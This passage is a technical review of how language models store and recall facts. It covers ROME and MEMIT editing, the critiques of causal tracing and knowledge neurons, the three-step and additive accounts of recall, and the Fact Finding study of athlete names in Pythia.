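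The edited model's free-form text also reflected the change. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 edits. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from constrained fine-tuning, but found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

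Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at every combination of layer and token. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to the peak in their traces. They took this agreement to confirm that the middle feed-forward layers store the facts.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that ROME has many limitations and that readers could infer too much from its results. Meng and colleagues themselves note that an edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model says after "The Space Needle is" does not change what it says after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

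ROME also changes only one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, can insert many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. When editing a single fact, the two methods differ only in how many layers they change.

### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Tracing and editing agree when results are averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether they also agree for individual facts. If GPT-J stores one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing each fact should work best in the layer that stores it.

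"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. The paper then used ROME to edit each fact in nine layers, one layer at a time, and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

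At layer 6, ROME's usual layer for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains:

| Factors used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
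| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, knowing where tracing places a fact therefore adds almost nothing to predicting how well the edit works. However, edit success varied little between most layers. ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so the large figure for the layer probably reflects mainly the failure of edits in the last one. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrases, neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset, which makes it less likely that the result is just a consequence of near-perfect scores.

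Inserting a false fact might also be the wrong test, since tracing restores a true one. The researchers therefore tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The clearest positive relationship, still only about 3%, came from a task that closely copies tracing by training the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject.

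### Replies to the mismatch

Hase and colleagues conclude only that tracing and editing test different things, not that tracing is worthless. They suggest that a strong edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. On this account, many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. The mismatch between tracing and editing results could also arise if a model has redundant routes to a fact.

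The result fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well, because the edited layer would then not have to match the traced one. But Hase and colleagues also made effective edits well outside the middle layers. They find this puzzling because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage to the model.

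The objection weakens the finding about tokens less. On average, ROME works better at the last subject token than at other tokens, which is consistent with the traces. Hase and colleagues accept this evidence but say a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

If an edit can succeed in weights that don't store the original fact, a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact was stored. The same is true of Dai and colleagues' edits to value vectors, although switching neurons off does test whether they contribute to the model's existing answer.

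### Grammar neurons and tooth pain

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection. They accept that feed-forward layers store patterns, but deny that these patterns amount to knowledge.

They first applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. In a sentence such as "Carl cures those horses", the noun requires "those" instead of "that". They ran the search in BERT on 283 pairs of determiners and nouns. One neuron appeared in the results for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another appeared for most of the singular pairs. By several measures, these neurons were as localised as those for facts, and they were in the same top layers.

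Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that had not been used to find it, including "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can grammatically modify a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but is more common with a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than the rule of grammar.

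Suppressing the neurons also had a small effect, overturning at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. For edits of factual knowledge neurons, Niu and colleagues cite previously reported success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME does not have this problem with the edited prompt itself, succeeding in 96% to 100% of their tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2. They therefore added two requirements that go beyond paraphrasing the relation. If the model is edited to say that Canada's capital is Rome, it should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. If it is edited to say that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it should say the same about people with tooth pain.

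Success rates on both requirements were much lower. In one example, GPT-2 XL named Rome as Canada's capital after the edit, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In another, the edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain and for odontalgia, the medical term. A grammar edit was just as narrow. After ROME changed the verb after "the authors" from "are" to "is", the model still used a plural verb after "the pilots".

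Niu and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation of whether edited models update facts that follow from the edit. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should then name Boston instead of Dublin as the city where that person studied. Edits passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple paraphrases.

ROME's formula predicts some of these failures. The edit affects "tooth pain" only to the extent that its key resembles the key for "toothache", and a prompt about Rome has a different key from one about Canada. The failures are evidence that the edited layer represents different names for the same thing differently, but the layer may still hold associations for those names.

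The earlier papers had anticipated some of the criticism. Meng and colleagues stated that edits work in one direction, and they treat the two directions as separate associations. Dai and colleagues called their edits a proof of concept. They expected their search to pick up some neurons for grammar, so they compared several wordings to filter these out. But that filter keeps neurons for whatever the wordings have in common. Niu and colleagues' prompts placed the same determiner and noun in 1,000 different contexts, so a neuron for determiner-noun agreement would pass the filter.

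Grammar neurons aren't evidence against the storage of facts either, since the same layers can hold both kinds of pattern. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. If knowledge requires that a change carry over to synonyms and simple consequences, ROME does not edit knowledge. These tests are still consistent with the narrower claim that some feed-forward weights link a particular name to a particular answer.

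Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about the limits of causal tracing, but reject their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help to change its behaviour. In their view, editing methods have failed because they are limited to feed-forward layers, and a better edit would have to account for the whole circuit, including attention.

### Comparing features before and after an edit

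In Circuit-Diff, Friedman and Song instead edit a fact to find out which other parts of the model change along with it.

They first edit a fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They chose MEMIT over ROME because several studies report that models spread facts over multiple layers. They then run the same prompt through the original and edited models and draw an attribution graph for each. Each graph shows which learned features are active at each token and how much they contribute to one another and to the answer. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a version of the transcoder in which each feature can contribute to all later layers. Both graphs use the same transcoder, which has about 426,000 features, so that features can be matched between them.

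A feature that is active only before the edit may represent the old answer, and one active only afterwards may represent the new one. Across 500 CounterFact edits, this criterion was far too loose. By this measure, 94.4% of the features in the edited graphs were new and 27.2% of those in the original graphs were lost. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much activations changed on prompts about neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not affect. When they counted only changes larger than 99% of the changes on those prompts, the shares fell to 14.0% and 3.2%.

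The researchers tested the selected features on 24 edits by forcing them to chosen activations in the original, unedited model. New features should raise the new answer's score, and lost features should lower the old answer's score. For comparison, they picked the same number of features by their influence on the answer in a single graph. The table shows the change in score for the top 5%, relative to the average score over the vocabulary.

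| Features tested | Circuit-Diff | Ranking by influence |
|---|---|---|
| New, all | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| New, above the threshold | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lost, all | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lost, above the threshold | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing the graphs thus helps to find features that produce the new answer, but for the old answer, a single graph of the unedited model works as well or better. Each result uses the strength and range of layers that worked best for that set, so the absolute effects are probably overestimates. Individual features rarely changed the score much.

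Another weakness is that the transcoder was trained to imitate the unedited model. In a test of 20 edits, the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation runs through features instead of error terms, typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on neighbouring prompts. In the Eiffel Tower example, the score was only 0.49 after the edit. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not fix this. Some apparently new features may therefore arise because the transcoder incorrectly represents a computation it was not trained on.

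Friedman and Song interpreted the selected features by looking at the tokens each one promotes and the texts that activate it most. They found features that detect the names of the two cities and others for the associated history and geography. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lost features were concentrated at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, well after the edited layers. These features are more likely to be part of how the model uses the fact than where it stores the fact.

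## Recall in three steps: who owns Beats Music

Hase and colleagues showed that an edit can succeed in layers other than those where the fact is located by tracing. This mismatch prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) to study how an unedited model gets from a question to its answer, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by". Beats Music is a streaming service, and the answer is "Apple".

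The experiments used CounterFact prompts that each model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The analysis was limited to the next token, so the answer was sometimes just the start of a name, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* describes three steps by which a model completes "Beats Music is owned by". In the first, called subject enrichment, early feed-forward layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last subject token. Meanwhile, attention brings information about the relation to the last position, "by". In later layers, attention heads at "by" perform attribute extraction, reading the enriched vector and picking out the attribute that fits the relation.

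### Blocking attention to the subject

The model can produce "Apple" at "by" only if some attention layer has moved information there from "Beats Music". Attention knockout tests which layers do this. An attention head scores each position and converts the scores to weights with softmax. Knockout sets a position's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so the head gets no information from that position.

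Suppose an attention head at "by" gives weights of 0.1 to "Beats", 0.5 to "Music", 0.1 to "is", 0.2 to "owned" and 0.1 to "by" itself. If we block attention to the two subject words, the other weights rise to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, because they must still sum to one.

Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to chosen words, blocking every head in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J, and measured the change in the answer's probability. This shows when information travels, whereas causal tracing looks for states that can restore an answer. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to all the other words, which they treated as the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. Relation information therefore seems to reach the last position before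 subject information does. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt, though the relation's effect spread over more layers.

A separate analysis used gradients to estimate how much each position contributes to the score of "Apple". The word "owned" mattered only in the first few layers, while the subject tokens continued to matter until deep in the network.

Most of the subject information comes from the last token of the subject's name. The prediction usually stayed the same when the prompt's last position could attend to that token but no other part of the name, whereas its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when the position could attend only to an earlier part.

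The 60% figure is partly due to the models' heavy reliance on the first position in the text, whatever token is there. In many prompts, that token belongs to the subject. When the first position was left unblocked, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, but the two peaks remained.

### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues projected the last subject token's vector onto the vocabulary to see what information it contained. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL include "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, but "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" at layer 35. For Iron Man, they include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" at layer 40.

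The attributes rate turns this impression into a number. It is the share of the 50 top tokens that appear on a list of words related to the subject. The researchers built each list automatically:

1. They searched Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs matching the subject's name.
2. They kept the paragraphs that contain the exact name in the text or in a title, which left 50 to 60 per subject on average.
3. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words such as "the", and tokens of fewer than three characters.

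The average list had 1,154 tokens for GPT-2 XL and 1,073 for GPT-J. If 20 of the top 50 tokens are on the list, the rate is 40%.

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, the rate at this token was much higher than at the subject's first token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. The average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words must come from the layers.

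However, the rate measures association rather than knowledge. A word is listed if it appears near the subject's name on Wikipedia, even if it isn't true of the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which could easily occur in paragraphs about him. A list for Beats Music would probably include the names of rival services. The rate also depends on the logit lens, which is less reliable in early layers, and it doesn't show whether the answer to the question is among the 50 tokens.

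### What the early feed-forward layers add

To find the source of the related words, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward layers at the last subject token to zero and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early feed-forward outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, enough to reduce a rate of 50% to 6%. Removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They found the same contrast in GPT-J.

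Removing the feed-forward outputs of ten layers takes away attributes, but it also gives the later layers a vector unlike those they received in training. Removing attention outputs has the same side effect and did far less damage, so the result is good evidence that subject enrichment depends mainly on feed-forward layers.

Some individual neurons add recognisable content. When GPT-2 XL processes "Beats Music", one of the strongest sub-updates in layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod", "iOS", "cloud" and "software". For United Launch Alliance, a company that launches spacecraft, a neuron in layer 1 promotes "jet", "aircraft" and "rockets". The researchers found these examples by hand and did not measure how common they are. The neurons also seem to represent broad topics. One that promotes Apple products and software in general could help answer the question about Beats Music without storing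 who owns it.

### Extracting one attribute

Only one of these attributes is needed at the last position. To find which layers supply it, Geva and colleagues projected each attention output at that position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. They called each match an extraction event. They then repeated the test while blocking attention to some positions, and also ran it on feed-forward outputs for comparison.

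| Outputs tested | Positions that attention could read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | All | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention | All except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention | Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention | Only the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Feed-forward | All | 31.3% | 41.0% |

The figures are the shares of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer. Extraction by attention is more common, but in nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no attention output had the answer as its top token.

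The researchers cite the fourth row as evidence that the important information is at the last subject token and the last position. It supports this better in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-J, where attention did better with the whole subject than with those two positions alone.

At extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does not simply copy the top-ranked token. The attributes rate counts only the top 50 tokens. These usually show that the model has identified the subject, but the answer itself may rank much lower.

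Extraction depends on enrichment. When the researchers made later attention layers read early versions of the subject's vectors, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early versions of the other words' vectors lowered the rate less, and those vectors were mostly prepared after the first layer.

### Facts in attention heads

An answer that ranks 1,000th in the vector and first in the attention output must gain its advantage from the heads' own weights. Geva and colleagues examined the matrix W that a head applies to the vectors it reads. Without running the model, they computed a score for every pair of tokens:

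g(t, u) = e_tᵀ W e_u

Here e_t and e_u are the embeddings of tokens t and u. A high score means the head promotes u when it reads t. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Macintosh", "Mac" and "Apple", among others.

In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head had the answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens for some token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings from subject to answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their strongest mappings included hundreds of pairs such as Chicago and Illinois.

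Some of these mappings are not facts about the subject. The researchers' examples include a head that links "van" to "Amsterdam", which helps with a question about Philippus van Limborch. But "van" occurs in many Dutch names, so the link makes "Amsterdam" a good guess and is not a fact about this man. The calculation is also approximate because it uses raw embeddings, while in a real run the head reads a vector that many layers have changed.

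*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that setting the weights of the top 1% of heads for one kind of knowledge to zero lowered the probability of the right answers by 53.3% in GPT-2 and 48.2% in Llama-7B. For unrelated kinds of knowledge, the probability fell by 9.5% and 8.7%. This test alone can't show that the heads store facts, because removing a head that only passes on an answer stored elsewhere would have a similar effect.

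These results count against the claim that facts are stored in feed-forward layers alone. The link between "iPod" and "Apple" is in the weights of an attention head, so editing a feed-forward layer would not change it. But the early feed-forward layers are still essential. Most extraction events had no matching head, and in those cases the link may depend on what the feed-forward layers added to the subject's vector.

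### A sum of separate contributions

In the three-step account, the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) argues that the model mostly adds up separate contributions from the subject and the relation, and that the right answer scores highest because it receives both kinds.

They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. They projected the output of every component at the last position to the vocabulary, and split each head's output according to the tokens it came from. They sorted the heads into three types:

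- **Subject heads** draw at least ten times as much of the answer's score from the subject as from the relation.
- **Relation heads** do the reverse.
- **Mixed heads** draw substantially on both.

Subject heads extract much the same attributes whatever the question is. After "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the model's top prediction is "Italy", and "Rome" comes third even though it isn't a country. Relation heads promote many possible answers, such as countries, almost regardless of the subject. That would explain why "Albania" comes second.

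The feed-forward layers at the last position also promote the relation's possible answers as a group. They raise the right answer somewhat less than the strongest of the other answers, and changing the subject has little effect on what they promote. This resembles the update that Merullo and colleagues used to raise the scores of capital cities in general. Chughtai and colleagues looked only at what these layers add directly to the prediction, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that early feed-forward layers help enrich the subject.

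An invented example shows how such contributions could pick "Apple".

| Token | Subject heads | Relation heads | Feed-forward layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Google | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| music | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With the subject heads alone, the top token would be "music", which is related to Beats Music but isn't a company. With only the relation heads and feed-forward layers, it would be "Google", a company with no connection to the subject. Only "Apple" receives support from both groups. If these were the only three tokens, softmax would give "Apple" a probability of 69%, even though it doesn't rank first in any single column.

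Across the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%. These percentages exclude several components that lowered the score. The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the prediction and measured the increase in loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability).

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | Feed-forward layers |
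|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that makes a product | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| Country where a landmark is | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Sport an athlete plays | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Main nutrient in a food | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For the first relation, the loss was 0.75 before any removal, equivalent to a probability of about 0.47. Removing the feed-forward contribution lowers the equivalent probability to about 0.07. A contribution that doesn't favour the right company can still matter this much because it raises companies above all the other words in the vocabulary.

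The two accounts agree about enrichment, and in both, attention heads are central to extraction. They differ on whether the relation controls what a head takes from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few cases where the question clearly affected how strongly a subject head attended to the subject, all involving countries. Extraction dropped when Geva and colleagues blocked the relation words, which fits either account. The heads may have lacked the information needed to select an attribute, or the sum may have lost the relation heads' contribution.

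The evidence for the additive account comes from a small dataset with simple categories such as sports and countries, and the researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between head types are somewhat arbitrary. The head types were also less distinct in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One relation head promoted basketball for a basketball player and soccer for a footballer, although it attended only to the relation words. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the subject, the head no longer favoured the correct sport. In this model, some information about the subject had therefore already reached the relation words.

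### Tests on newer models

*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) gives more evidence, from Mistral-7B-instruct, that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does. Wang, Whyte and Xu used causal tracing, adding noise to either the subject or the relation and then restoring clean states at the last position. Restoring states in layers 4 to 15 recovered the answer when the noise was on the relation, but not when it was on the subject. From layer 16 onwards, it recovered the answer in both cases.

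They then copied the last position's states from one prompt into another with a different subject and relation. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second for the language of China. If the copied states carry only the relation, the model should answer "Beijing". If they also carry the subject, it should answer "Paris". For capitals, when the last copied layer was between 9 and 17, the model gave the capital of the second prompt's subject in 88.3% of cases. When the last copied layer was later, it gave the first prompt's answer in 94.1%. However, all the prompts put the relation close to the end, which may help it reach the last position early.

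The order is less clear in *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which repeats attention knockout on English and non-English prompts. Blocking the subject and blocking the relation both did the most damage in layers 10 to 20. This study marked the relation words by hand instead of counting every word outside the subject as part of the relation, so some of the early effect in the 2023 experiment may have come from other words.

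In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) extend the account to four stages. They scored neurons in Llama-2-7B by how much each raised the answer's log probability, and traced which earlier feed-forward neurons activated the important parts of attention. On 889 questions such as "Mozart's mother is", enrichment and extraction happened at the subject, as in the 2023 account. Both then happened again in deeper layers, at the relation word and the last position, with feed-forward neurons taking part.

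The second round must distinguish "Maria", the name of Mozart's mother, from "Leopold", the name of his father. The vector at "Mozart's" is the same in both questions because the relation word comes later. Yu and colleagues propose that this vector supports both names, and that deeper layers store the link from Mozart's features and "mother" to "Maria". They found that the vectors supported the right name more strongly than the wrong one only at the relation word and the last position.

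That is consistent with their proposal, but they measured the lead in the whole hidden state, so the result doesn't show whether a feed-forward layer stored the specific answer. The same lead could come from adding two separate contributions, one from the subject that supports both names and one from the relation that supports women's names in general.

Their account also predicts difficulties with two-step questions. To complete "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model needs the attributes of Mozart's mother, Maria, but her name becomes available only in deep layers, after the layers that enrich subjects. On 568 such questions about people, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the intermediate person 42.4% of the time. Yu and colleagues then added a mechanism that lets an early layer read states from later ones, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of two-step questions rose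 from 11.5% to 47.8%. They trained the mechanism and compared the result with the unmodified model, so some of the gain may come from the training.

Which layers enrich the subject also varies between models. Choe and colleagues measured Qwen's dependence on early attention with a looser attributes rate, which also accepts words similar in meaning to those on the list. By the same measure, early attention mattered most in LLaMA-3.2-3B too, but early feed-forward layers mattered most in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the difference does not follow model families exactly. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, as in Qwen, early attention may matter only because it assembles the subject's name.

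*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that every language model tested has an early and a late site like those in Meng and colleagues' traces, and that both attention and feed-forward layers are involved at each. Two models that also accept images, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed the same two sites when a picture replaced the subject's name.

This account does not automatically apply to facts stated in the prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tests such facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Blocking attention from the answer position to the subject in the question had no effect in any group of layers. Blocking attention to the place where the prompt stated the answer removed 59% of the benefit of including it, but only in layers 23 to 27. The model read the answer from the place where the prompt stated it, and the subject's vector held no copy of it.

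## Michael Jordan's sport, traced through neurons and learned features

Early feed-forward layers add information about a subject to the vector at its last token, but removing ten layers at a time does not show how individual neurons do this. Names of people make a good test. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone implies basketball, so the model must combine the two tokens before it can retrieve his sport.

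Adding up evidence from each token isn't enough. Suppose every first name and every surname had its own basketball score, and the model answered "basketball" whenever the two scores added up to more than 1. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so their four scores must total more than 2. But "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" use the same four scores, so the model would also answer "basketball" for at least one of them.

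A nonlinear function avoids this problem by letting a neuron compute a logical AND. Suppose the neuron's input is 1 if "Michael" is present, plus 1 if "Jordan" is present, minus a constant 1. After ReLU, its activation is 1 for the full name and 0 for "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan".

### From the whole model to five layers

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for this computation in Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model. Each prompt gave one solved example, about Tiger Woods and golf, and then a line of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

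The Google DeepMind researchers started with several thousand athletes and kept those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. A few of these may be lucky guesses, since a random guess among three sports is right a third of the time.

To find where the answer comes from, they replaced each component's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a prompt about an athlete in another sport. Only a few attention heads had much effect, and these mostly attended to the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16, counting from zero. Multiplying this head's matrix by the output vectors for the three sports gives three directions. The predicted answer is the sport whose direction best matches the vector at "Jordan". This linear readout comes from the model's own weights, so it can't have learned the athletes' sports from the test data,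 as a trained classifier might.

They then removed more and more of the model and checked how many athletes the readout still classified correctly.

| What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% |
| Linear readout at the last name token, before layer 16 | 98% |
| The same readout after layer 6 | about 90% |
| The name alone, no attention from layer 2 onwards, readout after layer 6 | 85% |
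| The same, without feed-forward layer 1 | 81% |

The first figure is 100% because of how the team selected the athletes. Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic, which suggests that these two layers combine the parts of the name. For names of exactly two tokens, the team could also fix the attention weights at their averages with little additional loss. The input to feed-forward layer 2 is then the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

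The lookup therefore takes place mainly in feed-forward layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total. They turn a sum from which the sport is hard to read into a vector that makes it easy to read. Reading out the sport is a more specific test than Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, which counts any word associated with the subject. The lookup barely depends on the text before the name. Some later feed-forward layers also affect the answer, but the team suspects they amplify the sport rather than look it up.

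### Do single neurons recognise a name?

The first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, has each neuron respond to several athletes, since using one neuron per athlete would be easy to understand but wasteful. For example, a neuron might fire when the first name is Michael or Tim and the surname is Jordan or Duncan. It would also fire for "Tim Jordan", but other neurons would respond to other sets of athletes. The neurons' errors would tend to cancel out, while their contributions to the right answer would add up. Each neuron would read the name's tokens directly and write every known fact about the athlete, so a single layer could look up the facts.

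The Google DeepMind team found three kinds of evidence against this. If every neuron read the tokens directly, the five layers would not depend on one another's outputs. But predictions became clearly worse when the team replaced what one layer passed to another with an average, especially for connections that start at layer 2. A fixed transformation in layer 2 that later layers depend on, such as doubling the surname's vector, could explain part of the decline.

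The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete. The team found nine facts about Jordan that the model could complete, and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over all athletes, one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year Jordan entered the professional draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

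The third test asked whether the neurons that write the sport compute the AND themselves. It uses a quantity called the non-linear excess:

excess = E(Michael, Jordan) − E(other, Jordan) − E(Michael, other) + E(other, other)

Here E is the average activation for names of each kind. A neuron that only adds up evidence from the two tokens has an excess of 0. A perfect AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The researchers measured the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinearity, which let them separate neurons that combine the names from neurons that amplify an existing combination. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the excess that reached the sport readout arose in the neurons that wrote to it directly, so much of the combining must have happened in earlier neurons. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on this result because the calculation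 involved many subjective choices.

### Hashing and lookup

In the second hypothesis, early layers first "hash" the name, turning it into a vector almost orthogonal to that of every other name, even one that shares a token. Later layers then look up the hashed name. A neuron whose key is the sum of all baseball players' hashed vectors could detect any of those players without also firing for mixtures of their names.

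The Google DeepMind team found evidence against pure hashing, which would treat known and invented names alike and carry no information about sport. In layers 1 and 2, feed-forward outputs were already larger for known names than for unknown ones. The accuracy of a classifier trained on 80% of the athletes and tested on the rest also rose fairly smoothly through the layers. It was about 50% on the summed name tokens, against 33% for chance, and improved most noticeably between layers 4 and 5. If hashing layers and lookup layers were cleanly divided, accuracy would have stayed low at first and then risen sharply.

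A weaker version may still be right. The team compared the midpoint of a layer's outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" with the midpoint for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If the layer were linear, the two midpoints would coincide. They divided the distance between the midpoints by the distance for unrelated unknown names, so a score of 0 means the layer is linear and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than any others. Most of the five layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. Layers with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have made the layers better at separating names that share tokens. But separating names could be just one of several things they do.

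One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it fired more strongly for the baseball player 89.3% of the time. Fixing it at its average activation raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right answer from 0.85 to 0.75. The neuron partly amplifies information that earlier layers had written, since its input and output weights point in similar directions. When the team removed the overlapping directions from its input, it still separated baseball players from others 83% of the time, so it probably does some lookup as well. It also responds to text that isn't about baseball, and on Wikipedia it fired on "External" in "External Links" and on part of "goalkeeping".

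### A multi-token embedding

Nanda and colleagues concluded that early feed-forward layers act as a "multi-token embedding". These layers map a name of several tokens to a vector, as the embedding table does for a single token, and later layers can read attributes such as the sport from that vector. The researchers' best guess is that this mapping has little further internal structure to understand. They recommend studying what the vectors represent and how later layers use them, rather than how early layers compute them.

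Besides looking up names, early layers draw on some distant text, especially at punctuation and common function words. In a separate test on ordinary text, the team cut off all but the most recent tokens and compared the resulting vectors with those from the full text. In early layers, the vectors were very similar but not identical, and they were least similar at those tokens.

The team gave up on a full account after six or seven months of full-time work. Their failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that no explanation exists, because they tested only two of many families of hypotheses and had only 1,500 facts to constrain about 50,000 neurons. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative and suggested pursuing other approaches, such as transcoders.

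### Superposition and the limits of memorisation

One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. For example, a plane can hold three features whose directions are 120° apart, so that the dot product between any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, reading off all three gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU changes the negative values to zero, so two dimensions represent three features without error. But if the first two features are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works best when features rarely occur together.

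Facts about people suit superposition well because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token. They guess that Pythia 2.8B has learned more than 50,000 facts, and that GPT-3 has learned more facts than its 4.7 million neurons. If so, a neuron must help store many facts. A fact spread over many neurons is also hard to trace through a nonlinear layer, because each neuron's activation depends on everything else that feeds into it.

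Superposition alone does not make a computation unreadable. The Google DeepMind team also argues that some computations may have no useful intermediate results to find. Suppose a network has to learn whether each of many points on a page is red or blue. If the colours form a checkerboard, the network can work out which square a point is in and then give that square's colour. The square is a useful intermediate result that a researcher might find in the hidden states. If the colours are random, the network can only memorise each point.

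Facts about athletes are closer to random. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help predict Donovan Mitchell's team. A network can memorise such facts with neurons that each respond to an arbitrary mixture of people, as long as their combined output favours the right answer for each person. One neuron might have a value of 3 for James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. The only complete description of such a neuron may be a list of its responses to each person.

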